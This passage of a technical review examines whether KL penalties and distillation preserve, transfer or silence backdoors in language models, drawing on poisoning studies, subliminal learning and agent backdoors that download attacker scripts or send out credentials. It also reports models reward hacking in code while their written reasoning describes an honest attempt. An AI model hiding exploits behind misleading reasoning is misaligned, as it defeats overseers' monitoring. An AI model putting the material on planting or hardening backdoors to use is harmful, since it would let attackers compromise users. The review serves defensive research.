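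The researchers ran this training without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.02, where the KL term made up about 2–3% of the total loss. The models learned to exploit the flaws in both conditions. Without the penalty, Olmo's written reasoning generally described what its code did. With the penalty, in all three repetitions, the reasoning stayed closer to the reference model's style of describing an honest attempt, while the code exploited the flaws. In Qwen, which was tested once, the reasoning did not match the code about 70% of the time without the penalty and almost always with it.

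UK AISI prefers the explanation that the models could find the exploits without writing about them, so the reward did not depend on the reasoning text. The penalty was therefore the main influence on that text, and a small β was enough to shape it. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, the disagreement rate fell by about half, which supports the explanation but leaves some of the effect unexplained. No backdoor was involved, but the same thing could happen within the marmalade assistant's replies, where a strong reward for correct conversions could change the recipe while a weak penalty preserved the penguin fact after it.

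### Anchoring without a penalty

Policies tend to stay near their starting model even when β is zero, partly because the steps are small. The baseline run by He and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of one millionth. Clipping also limits each update. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when steps are small, clipping keeps the divergence between successive policies below a bound proportional to the square of the clip range. Lambert describes some newer recipes for tool-using agents that go further, discarding the gradient from any token whose probability has moved too far from the one assigned by the model that generated it.

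Unlike a KL penalty, clipping and small update steps don't pull the model back toward the fixed reference model. They slow the loss of a backdoor, but do nothing to bring it back once it is gone.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the stored weights of public models before and after training. Between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged in twelve models trained with reinforcement learning, compared with between 0.6% and 19% in three trained with SFT. Part of the difference comes from the coarse number format used to store the weights, in which very small changes disappear. Raising the learning rate made most of the unchanged weights change. For a backdoor, where the changes occur may matter more than how many there are. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights, and the changes tended to fall outside the weights that contribute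 most to each layer's main patterns. A backdoor in parts of the network that reinforcement learning rarely alters might therefore survive training on many different clean datasets, though this study did not test a backdoor.

Low-rank training also limits how much the model changes. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition can suppress a backdoor without erasing what produces it, so anyone who removes the addition gets the backdoored model back. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such small additions can match full training in reinforcement learning because the useful updates are small, and that freezing the base weights further restrains change.

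Training a policy on its own samples also helps keep it close to the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept their earlier abilities better. To find out why reinforcement learning drifts less than SFT, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two learned from the policy's own replies and two from outside examples, and one method in each pair also trained against wrong answers. The methods that used the policy's own replies stayed closer to the original model, while training against wrong answers made little difference.

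This reliance on the policy's own replies can delay the removal of a backdoor. On marmalade prompts the assistant gives a clean reply 1% of the time, so a group of 16 samples has about a 15% chance of including one. If a group has no clean replies, the reward cannot favour them. The same problem affects hidden objectives that have no trigger. SFT on clean examples avoids this delay because the policy does not have to produce the examples itself.

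Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and some simplifying assumptions, training without a penalty converges to the always-passing policy closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any policy, this is the starting model restricted to passing replies, which is also the policy that training with a KL penalty approaches as the penalty shrinks to zero. So when the reward doesn't depend on whether a reply contains penguins, removing the penalty may leave penguins just as common.

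The proof assumes a more regular set of possible policies than a neural network provides, and ordinary gradient steps can entrench the backdoor more than the proof suggests. Suppose half of the assistant's conversions are correct, penguins appear in 99% of both correct and incorrect replies, and training can adjust each kind of reply separately. The correct replies with penguins are 99 times as common as the correct ones without, so they receive 99 times the upward push. Without a KL penalty, their share of the correct replies then rises above 99%. In this simple case, a penalty would hold the rate down to the reference's level.

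It is less certain how far this closeness protects behaviour on other prompts. The 96% figure for how well drift predicts forgetting came from a small image classifier. The figure for the language models was 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain the link. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two models whose outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount on another measure. One had retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A small divergence on clean prompts is therefore weak evidence about how a backdoor has changed on untested prompts.

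### Setting β to zero

With β at zero, nothing pulls a corrected policy back toward its old behaviour, and the reward can reduce that behaviour below the level that Δ/β would otherwise set. This clearly helps when training includes the trigger and the reward penalizes the behaviour that follows. If training never includes the trigger, removing the penalty affects the backdoor only indirectly, through shared weights. The policy may then drift further on ordinary prompts, which may accidentally damage both the backdoor and useful skills.

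Researchers disagree about how useful the penalty is for preserving those skills. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* says that removing it is often unwise because it helps prevent incoherent output. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models without a penalty that forgot very little, but each model learned only one new task. Luo and colleagues found substantial forgetting over five tasks, with or without the penalty. They reduced it by limiting further changes to the weights that had changed most during earlier tasks, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy to 67.3%. This method protects old behaviour on prompts that no longer appear in training, which the usual penalty does not do directly. If one of the earlier tasks had planted a backdoor, the method might well protect the backdoor too.

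A comparison of runs with and without the penalty has to keep the learning rate, clipping and training data the same. If the backdoor survives equally well in both runs, friction and inertia are enough to explain its survival. The experimenter also has to check that the penalty works as intended. With k1 in the loss, a run labelled β = 0.05 has no more pull toward the reference model than a run with β = 0. Tang and Munos report faulty KL gradients in a number of open-source projects and papers.

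## Training a clean model toward a compromised one

In ordinary tuning, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so a backdoor may survive because the KL penalty preserved it or because the rest of training didn't remove it. Repeating the run with β = 0 helps separate these explanations only if the two runs end differently. If the backdoor survives both, the experimenter still doesn't know how strongly the penalty would have pushed a policy that had lost the backdoor to relearn it.

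Distillation avoids this problem. Developers train one model, the *student*, to match the output probabilities of another, the *teacher*. The student can start clean, in which case inertia would tend to keep the backdoor out. If a clean student picks up the bad behaviour without being given examples of it to copy, the behaviour must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

### A KL penalty with no reward

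In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes replies to a set of prompts, a frozen teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, write the objective that the student maximizes as

−KL(student ‖ teacher)

Training a clean student toward a compromised teacher uses the usual objective, expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference), with the student as the policy, the teacher as the reference and a reward of zero for every reply. Because the reward is always zero, β only scales the gradient. The best possible student is an exact copy of the teacher, including its backdoor.

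When every reply to a prompt earns the same reward, only the KL penalty affects training, so reinforcement learning on that prompt amounts to distillation from the reference, with the KL coefficient β setting its strength.

Distillation experiments are an imperfect stand-in for a KL penalty. They often compare the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, whereas reinforcement learning usually compares only the probabilities of the token that the policy sampled. They also have no reward that could oppose the pull toward the compromised model. On the other hand, a corrected policy may still contain much of what produced the backdoor, so the backdoor might return to it faster than a clean student would learn it.

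### Backdoors in models that read images

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, measured this kind of transfer in three open families of vision-language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They built each teacher by fine-tuning an official model on images, 5% of which had a faint textured patch in the bottom-right corner and were paired with a refusal to describe the picture. The students were official models without this fine-tuning, trained for up to 800 steps on their own replies, with KL(student ‖ teacher) computed over the whole vocabulary. The researchers added the patch to a chosen share of the students' training images but supplied no refusals to copy.

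The table gives average attack success rates over three runs on Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Teacher → student | Training step | Triggered shares with 0% ASR | ASR at the next share tested | ASR at the share after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 → 7 | 400 | 0–5% | 3.9% (at 7.5%) | 99.1% (at 10%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 → 7 | 400 | 0–10% | 99.4% (at 12.5%) | 99.8% (at 15%) |
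| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 → 7 | 400 | 0–5% | 66.5% (at 7.5%) | 99.7% (at 10%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 → 3 | 400 | 0–7.5% | 72.8% (at 10%) | 98.6% (at 12.5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8 → 8 | 100 | 0% | 34.7% (at 2.5%) | 97.5% (at 5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8 → 2 | 100 | 0–2.5% | 72.0% (at 5%) | 85.0% (at 7.5%) |

In all these settings, the students refused fewer than 2% of images without the patch, so an ordinary test would have found little wrong.

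The backdoor also appears abruptly during training. With 15% of images triggered, the ASR of the LLaVA student with the 13-billion-parameter teacher was still zero at step 150, but reached about 90% at step 200 and nearly 100% by step 300. With 10% triggered, the smaller Qwen student's ASR jumped between steps 350 and 400. Near the jump, repeated runs can give completely different results. The 66.5% in the table has a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near zero.

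Fu and colleagues explain the delay with a formula that matches the KL penalty's pull on the marmalade assistant, apart from the factor β:

q × (1 − q) × (target log-odds − current log-odds)

Here q is the student's current probability of refusing, and the target depends mainly on the teacher. A clean student almost never refuses, so q is tiny and the pull toward the target is weak, even though the student is far from it.

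Suppose a clean student adds penguin facts to 0.1% of its marmalade replies and its teacher adds them to 99%. The pull is about 0.011 at the start and 1.15 once the student reaches 50%, which is 100 times as strong. If the student starts at one in a million instead, its initial pull is about 600 times weaker than at 0.1%. If few training prompts contain the trigger, the run may end before this slow phase does. The formula also applies to a corrected policy. The pull is 0.09 if the correction leaves penguin facts in 1% of replies, about eight times the pull at 0.1%, so a more thorough correction should take longer to reverse.

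Once a student starts refusing, its training replies contain more half-finished refusals, and the teacher's probabilities favour completing them. This speeds up the growth but isn't essential. When the researchers removed every refusal from the training replies, the ASR at step 400 still ranged from 78% to 99.7% across the six pairs, so the teacher's probabilities along ordinary replies were enough to install the backdoor.

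### The order of the divergence and the source of the replies

Papers on distillation call KL(student ‖ teacher), the usual order for a KL penalty, "reverse KL" and KL(teacher ‖ student) "forward KL". Fu and colleagues compared the two on the smaller Qwen student, using replies that either the teacher or the student had generated before training.

On teacher-written replies, KL(teacher ‖ student) transferred the backdoor more strongly than KL(student ‖ teacher). On student-written replies, the usual order had the higher attack success rate at step 200 when 12.5% or 15% of the images were triggered, but by step 500 the opposite order reached 90% with a smaller share of triggered images. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the replies mattered much more for the usual order than for the opposite one.

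The gradients explain part of this. If there are only two kinds of reply, the size of the opposite order's gradient on the student's log-odds is the teacher's rate minus the student's rate. For the student that starts at 0.1% penguins, that is 0.989, compared with 0.011 for the usual order. The opposite order therefore has no slow start when the code compares full distributions. This calculation doesn't explain why the usual order was ahead at step 200 on student-written replies.

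Another experiment kept the usual order and changed how often the student wrote new replies. At step 400, the ASR was 74.0% when the student wrote fresh replies at every step and 0.4% when its initial replies were reused throughout. By step 800, the ASRs were 98.1% and 98.9%, respectively. Fresh sampling made the backdoor appear sooner, but a KL term can install a backdoor even when the only training text is replies the student wrote while it was still clean.

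### Whether the trigger was in the training data

In every successful run in the table, the student's training data included images with the trigger. When the data included none, the ASR was zero for all six pairs. These experiments therefore show that a KL term can install a backdoor when it is applied on prompts that activate the backdoor, as expected from the gradient. They provide no evidence that a penalty on clean prompts would do so.

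They don't rule it out either. In four of the six pairs, a triggered share of 5% also gave an ASR of zero at step 400, although larger shares brought the ASR close to 100%. The InternVL students had trained for only 100 steps. A zero at this stage could mean that nothing is happening or that the change is still too small to see.

Fu and colleagues report an exception in the same study. They built a teacher whose trigger was a faint random texture over the whole image, and trained it to give normal replies to textured images while raising the probability of words that begin a refusal. A student distilled from this teacher on clean public photographs refused 73% of textured images and 5% of clean ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs contain enough fine texture to activate the trigger weakly, but say the mechanism remains unclear. Removing known triggers from a dataset may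 therefore not be enough if common inputs resemble them.

### Backdoors in text models

Text experiments reach similar results with fewer triggered prompts. Luo, Qi and colleagues studied distillation as a way of making models safer. Their Qwen2.5 teachers refused harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. With 1,000 clean prompts and 3% poisoning, a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size answered about 67% of triggered harmful requests, and a 7-billion-parameter student answered about 50%. On requests without the trigger, both students became safer and gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time.

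With only 10 triggered prompts, the smaller student's ASR was near zero after eight passes through the data and about 67% after sixteen. A tester who knew the trigger and checked after the eighth pass would have concluded that the backdoor had not transferred.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues, who also ran the visual study, tested text triggers in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026). They used rare but natural words, such as "atlas". With about 50 triggered prompts in 10,000, the attack success rate was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the models. The researchers then altered the teacher's probabilities so that the student had the same target for the triggered and clean versions of a prompt. This nearly eliminated the difference between the student's behaviour with and without the trigger, which is good evidence that the backdoor is transmitted through the teacher's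 probabilities on triggered prompts.

The two studies' results conflict on which kind of distillation is riskier. In one text comparison, with 2% of prompts triggered, on-policy distillation gave an attack success rate of 89.2%, against 53% to 62% for three methods that used fixed teacher replies. In the visual study, the methods with fixed teacher replies started transferring the backdoor earlier. The results may differ because the text backdoor consists of answering harmful requests, which a small clean model may already do occasionally, making the initial pull toward the backdoor stronger. Neither study tests this explanation.

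Luo, Qi and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the divergence between student and teacher. One used the student's 4 or 16 most likely next tokens, and the other used only the token it sampled, which is closer to how reinforcement learning code estimates a KL penalty. With 10 triggered prompts, training with the first estimate raised ASR above 40% by the twelfth pass, while training with the second left it near zero. They attribute the difference to the student getting direct feedback only on the tokens compared, which early in training include few that the backdoored teacher is likely to produce. An ordinary KL penalty may therefore restore a backdoor that has almost disappeared more slowly than the distillation results suggest. Limiting the size of each token's feedback delayed the transfer further in some settings but did not reliably prevent it.

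### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When no training prompt activates the hidden behaviour, it can transfer only indirectly, through shared weights. The main evidence for this route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment with cats, in which a prompt tells the teacher model to be obsessed with them and the student, after training on numbers the teacher generated, sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

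The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested every teacher-student pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. The teachers had a prompt that made them misaligned, and they wrote only number sequences. A Qwen student of the Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, while Llama and Gemma students of that teacher did so less than 0.5% of the time. All six mixed pairings scored below the matching same-model pairings. The Llama student's low rate is weak evidence, though, because it reached only 0.8% even with a Llama teacher.

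Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. It assumes the teacher and student begin with identical weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss, such as a loss that falls as the model expresses more fondness for penguins. The student then takes one small gradient step toward matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs, using squared error or cross-entropy. The angle between the two steps is never more than 90 degrees. Unless it is exactly 90 degrees, small enough steps also lower the student's penguin loss.

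The proof is short in outline. Call the teacher's step d, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each weight, on the inputs that the student imitates. To a first approximation, the teacher's scores on those inputs differ from the student's by J × d. The student's gradient converts that difference back into a change of weights proportional to

Jᵀ × H × J × d

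where the matrix H describes how the matching loss responds to differences in scores. To see how far this step points along d, take the dot product of the two, which is (J × d)ᵀ × H × (J × d). For squared error this is a sum of squares, and for cross-entropy it is a variance, so it can't be negative. Since d points straight downhill on the penguin loss, any small step with a positive component along d lowers that loss.

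With cross-entropy, the dot product is also approximately twice the KL divergence between the teacher and the student on the imitated inputs. The side effect on the hidden trait therefore depends on the visible difference between the two models on those inputs.

### From the theorem to a KL penalty on harmless prompts

The same algebra applies to a KL penalty, because the divergence has the same quadratic approximation in either direction when the models are close. If one small corrective training step has made penguins rarer and slightly changed the replies about soup, a step that reduces the penalty on soup prompts will, at least to a first approximation, partly undo the correction by raising the loss it had lowered.

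The penalty may undo only a small part of the correction. For example, a model might have two weights, with soup replies depending on the first weight plus a tenth of the second, and the penguin habit depending only on the second. Both weights are one unit lower in the corrected policy than in the reference. If gradient descent reduces the penalty on soup prompts until the soup replies match the reference exactly, the first weight rises by 1.09 and the second by 0.11. The penalty is then zero, but the weight that controls penguins has moved only 11% of the way back to its reference value.

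A well-hidden backdoor should transfer especially weakly, since the poisoned model behaves almost normally without the trigger. A broad disposition is likely to leave traces in more replies. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found a contrast of this kind in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned one teacher on a set of science questions and had it write number sequences. A small Qwen student trained on those sequences scored 56.3% on the science test, compared with 47.4% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Students trained on text from backdoored teachers acquired essentially none of the backdoor.

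The backdoor did pass to students when they were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. This setup is the closest available test of a KL penalty on harmless prompts. Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, then trained students on 3,000 general-knowledge questions with a pure KL loss and no examples of the backdoor. For three arbitrary triggers, such as the string "BadMagic", the students refused between 6.5% and 46% of triggered prompts, compared with at most 6% before distillation. When the students instead matched the teacher's probabilities on prompts about number sequences, they refused an average of 9.9% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% before training.

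A trigger made of words common in the questions ("name", "difference" and "many") did better, reaching 85.5% in one student. This result is less informative about harmless prompts because parts of the trigger appeared throughout the training data.

The experiments with arbitrary triggers show that training a student to match a backdoored model on ordinary prompts can install part of the backdoor. Shared starting weights can't fully explain this, because it also happened when student and teacher differed in size. The teachers refused 2% to 5.5% of prompts without a trigger, so these refusals may have supplied some of the training signal. Most of the experiments were also run only once. The results contrast with the zeros in the visual study, but that study used different triggers, replies and training methods, any of which could explain the contrast.

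The theorem covers only one of the thousands of steps in training. Liu and colleagues studied longer runs. They scored each number sequence by how much more likely it was under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral ones, and measured how far the student's internal preferences moved. For a single update, the correlation between the score and the movement was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation across groups was between 0.77 and 0.85. Small biases that were hard to detect in individual updates thus accumulated over training.

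None of these experiments trains a corrected policy with a reward and a KL penalty on clean prompts. They make it plausible that such a penalty could restore a little of a hidden behaviour, particularly a broad one, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### When the anchor is clean

The trait-drift experiments also cover the reverse case, in which the training data comes from a compromised model. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number sequences generated by a misaligned copy of itself, after which 29.55% of its answers were misaligned. They then repeated the training with KL regularization at five strengths. KL regularization normally keeps a student model close to the model it started from. Here that was the ordinary Qwen model, which gave no misaligned answers in their test.

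| Strength of the KL term | Misaligned answers | Change in accuracy on the number task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.55% | – |
| 0.5 | 26.29% | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | 20.06% | −3.5 |
| 1.5 | 13.58% | −6.5 |
| 2.0 | 9.87% | −8.8 |
| 5.0 | 3.57% | −12.3 |

The same penalty that would preserve the marmalade assistant's penguins keeps misalignment out here, because the reference model isn't misaligned. It also keeps the model from fully learning the number task the developers wanted to teach it. The KL divergence measures every change in the replies, so raising the penalty suppresses both the task and the misalignment.

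A more selective penalty cut misaligned answers to 6.45% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The researchers estimated the direction in which the student's preferences moved as it took on the trait, and penalized movement only in that direction. They could do this only because they already knew which trait to look for. A KL penalty toward a clean model doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require developers to know that the model is clean.

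## Backdoors that survived anchored tuning and backdoors that were silenced

When a company tunes a model that somebody else has poisoned, the policy and its reference both start with the backdoor. Several research groups have tried this with clean data and ordinary penalty strengths. Some backdoors survived almost unchanged, while others almost completely stopped working.

### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

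Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining and measured it after every later training stage. Their command-line agents, which turn a request into a command for the user's computer, had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads and runs a script controlled by the attacker. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, and all later training data was clean.

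The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The most effective poison documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in the style of a manual page or a note about a software change.

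Post-training began with SFT on about 144,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe replies. DPO followed, using about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe replies, with β = 0.2 and the SFT model as the reference. The last stage was GRPO on 200 shell tasks, with the k3 penalty at β = 0.02. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs. In the "any of 32" rows, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled replies contains the attacker's command.

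| Trigger and model size | Measure | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 4 billion | any of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, 4 billion | per reply | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | any of 32 | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 0.6 billion | any of 32 | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | any of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
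| Rare string, 4 billion | per reply | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | any of 32 | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | any of 32 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

DPO left the backdoor essentially unchanged, and GRPO lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by at most about 4 percentage points. ASR after post-training rose with model size for both triggers, although repeated runs differed a lot. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter runs ended between 24% and 84%, and the 4-billion-parameter runs between 88% and 97%.

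Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that may meet the trigger many times. Comparing the two measures also shows that a minority of prompts account for most of the successes. If every rare-string prompt had a 2.2% chance of success per reply, about half would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 13.1% did.

The controls indicate that the behaviour depended on both the poison and the trigger. Models pretrained without the poison never produced the attacker's command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies when the researchers removed the trigger, a rare string, from the test prompts. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

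Hu and colleagues explain that the figures after pretraining were low because the models had not yet learned the agent's chat format, and that the backdoor already in them appeared once clean SFT taught them that format. DPO then used this SFT model as its reference, so the anchor contained the backdoor in its active form.

Poison written as sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger worked much less well. With the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, it gave an ASR of 3.3% after SFT and 3.2% after GRPO. The style of the poison therefore affected how well the model learned the backdoor, but there was little sign that it affected how well the backdoor survived the anchored stages. In single runs with the rare string, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, lowered the final ASR from 20.0% to 1.4%.

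### Whether the penalty kept it there

Hu and colleagues did not repeat the tuning without a penalty, so their results cannot show that the penalty helped the backdoor survive. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that the penalty was too weak to protect the backdoor against a reward that opposed it.

Suppose the GRPO tasks had included the file-path trigger, with a reward of 1 for the correct command and 0 for the attacker's. If the reference model gives the attacker's command half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 gives it in about 1% of replies under k3 and almost never under the usual direction of the KL divergence. DPO at β = 0.2 would reduce the rate of the attacker's command from 49% to 1% if raters preferred the clean reply in only about 71% of comparisons.

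The backdoor more likely survived because neither stage directly discouraged the planted command on triggered prompts. The DPO pairs concerned safe and unsafe conversation, and the GRPO tasks were clean. The penalty may have limited accidental damage to the backdoor by keeping replies to other prompts close to the reference, but nobody has measured this.

Experiments with coding agents make inertia more plausible, because the backdoor survived a stage that had no anchor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three coding models to send a credentials file to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Every model did so on all 100 triggered test prompts. The researchers then trained the models on clean examples of software repair for 3,000 SFT updates, followed by 150 steps of GRPO with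 a reward for fixing the software.

| Model size (parameters) | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 7 billion, strengthened backdoor | – | 74% | 76% |

SFT removed most of the behaviour, and GRPO left the rest in place. With only 100 test prompts, changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, but that is a difference of only six prompts. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open. They also cite an earlier study of poisoned agents, *Malice in Agentland*, in which GRPO improved ordinary performance and left the ASR essentially unchanged.

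The last row of the table comes from an attacker who prepared the model for later tuning. Zhan and colleagues start from the effect of one small clean update on the backdoor loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the planted reply on triggered prompts:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − step size × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot product in the brackets is negative if learning the clean task and the backdoor require opposing changes to the weights, and the clean update then weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. An attacker can therefore start with a lower backdoor loss, or arrange the weights so that the two gradients conflict less. The researchers did both without seeing the developer's training data, and ASR after SFT rose from 20% to 74%. The agents ended up equally good at repairing software. This backdoor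 survived 3,000 SFT updates with no penalty to preserve it.

### Backdoors that fade slowly

Poisoned pretraining data can also plant backdoors that change what a chatbot writes. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean SFT and DPO. A backdoor that makes the model write gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it had a clear effect even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. A backdoor that makes the model repeat private text from its prompt also survived, as did a bias in product and factual comparisons that needs no trigger. A backdoor for answering harmful requests did not measurably survive.

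Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors again in another family of models, so the planting seems reproducible. Their comparison covers pretraining, but the claim about survival depends on the later SFT and DPO.

A backdoor preserved by inertia can still decay with further training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. The speed of decay differed among three ways of mixing the poison into the data, although all three had initially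 produced an ASR of nearly 100%.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger. When the poisoned examples came first, it took about 100,000 clean examples without harmful requests to bring the ASR close to zero. None of these runs had a KL penalty, so they show how a backdoor fades when nothing keeps the policy close to a poisoned reference. Souly and colleagues say that their work does not establish how well such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

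### Anchored tuning that silenced a backdoor

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that a penalty for moving away from a poisoned model did not keep its backdoor working. They planted the backdoor during SFT in three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that ended with a particular ordinary-sounding sentence. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the SFT data (2%) raised the attack success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost every harmful request without the sentence.

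The researchers then trained the poisoned models on clean human judgments of which replies are less harmful. They used either DPO at β = 0.1 or PPO at β = 0.3, with the poisoned SFT model as the reference in both cases. ASR fell to near zero in all four models. The main DPO runs started from less heavily poisoned models, with 0.5% of refusals poisoned, but the smallest Qwen model had an ASR of 0% after clean DPO even when 4% of its refusals had been poisoned. A separately trained clean reward model also gave similar scores to replies with and without the trigger, so there was little sign of partly harmful answers.

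This result fits the log-odds formula if what the model learned about harmful requests carries over to requests with the trigger. At β = 0.3, lowering a 90% rate to 1% requires a reward gap of about 2. Reward-model scores can differ by far more. In one Llama experiment, where the backdoor was working, the clean reward model scored triggered replies −5.23 on average and untriggered ones 1.14. The comparison is rough because training code can rescale rewards, but a penalty of this strength probably would not protect behaviour that the reward model scores so low.

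Sanderson and colleagues then also poisoned the preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some pairs that contained the trigger. They report these results for the smallest Qwen model after DPO.

| Share of SFT refusals poisoned | Share of DPO pairs poisoned | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

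DPO poison alone, at 1.5%, was enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.8%. Adding SFT poison mainly reduced how much DPO poison the attack needed and made the attack take effect sooner.

In the PPO runs, the two attacks depended on each other much more. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on a model with clean SFT. The same poisoning produced a strong backdoor in the larger models when the SFT data was also poisoned, though the smallest Qwen model resisted even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had deactivated the SFT backdoor without eliminating it.

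### Deactivated or removed

A backdoor is silenced if it no longer responds to its trigger but the weights still contain most of what produced the behavior. A little further training could then restore it. Restoring a backdoor that has been removed should take about as much training as planting it in a model that never had it.

The combined attacks do not test this difference. In those runs, poisoned preference training directly followed poisoned SFT, so the backdoor was still working when the second attack began. These runs show that a working backdoor helps a later attack, which could be true even if clean preference training removes backdoors completely.

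The KL penalty may explain part of this help. The PPO reference was the poisoned SFT model, and the poisoned runs included prompts with the trigger. If that reference complies 90% of the time and the poisoned reward model scores harmful replies and refusals equally, the optimal policy also complies 90% of the time. If the reference complies only 0.1% of the time, reaching even 50% at β = 0.3 would require the reward model to score harmful replies about 2.1 higher than refusals. Training with a reward model slightly biased toward harmful replies could therefore preserve an existing backdoor but fail to create a new one. A run with β = 0 would show how much of the effect comes from the penalty, but Sanderson and colleagues do not report one.

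In another test, they planted the SFT backdoor, silenced it with clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. The backdoor did not return in the 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen model. They describe the clean DPO stage as a filter that largely suppresses the backdoor before PPO. The result counts against the claim that clean DPO merely deactivated the backdoor, at least when the attempt to revive it uses PPO.

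It doesn't prove removal either, because PPO may never sample a harmful reply that has become very rare. The anchor had also changed. The PPO stage used the model after clean DPO as its reference, so the penalty favoured refusing triggered requests rather than complying with them, as it had before.

A near-zero attack success rate cannot distinguish the two cases. Sanderson and colleagues tested 250 prompts, and a model that complies 1% of the time would give no harmful replies in such a test about 8% of the time. Rates of 1% and 0.001% both look close to zero, but their log-odds differ by about 6.9. Comparing the probabilities that a silenced model and a never-poisoned model assign to the same harmful replies would reveal differences that sampling misses. Another test would be to train both models on the same small amount of poisoned data and measure which learns the behaviour faster.

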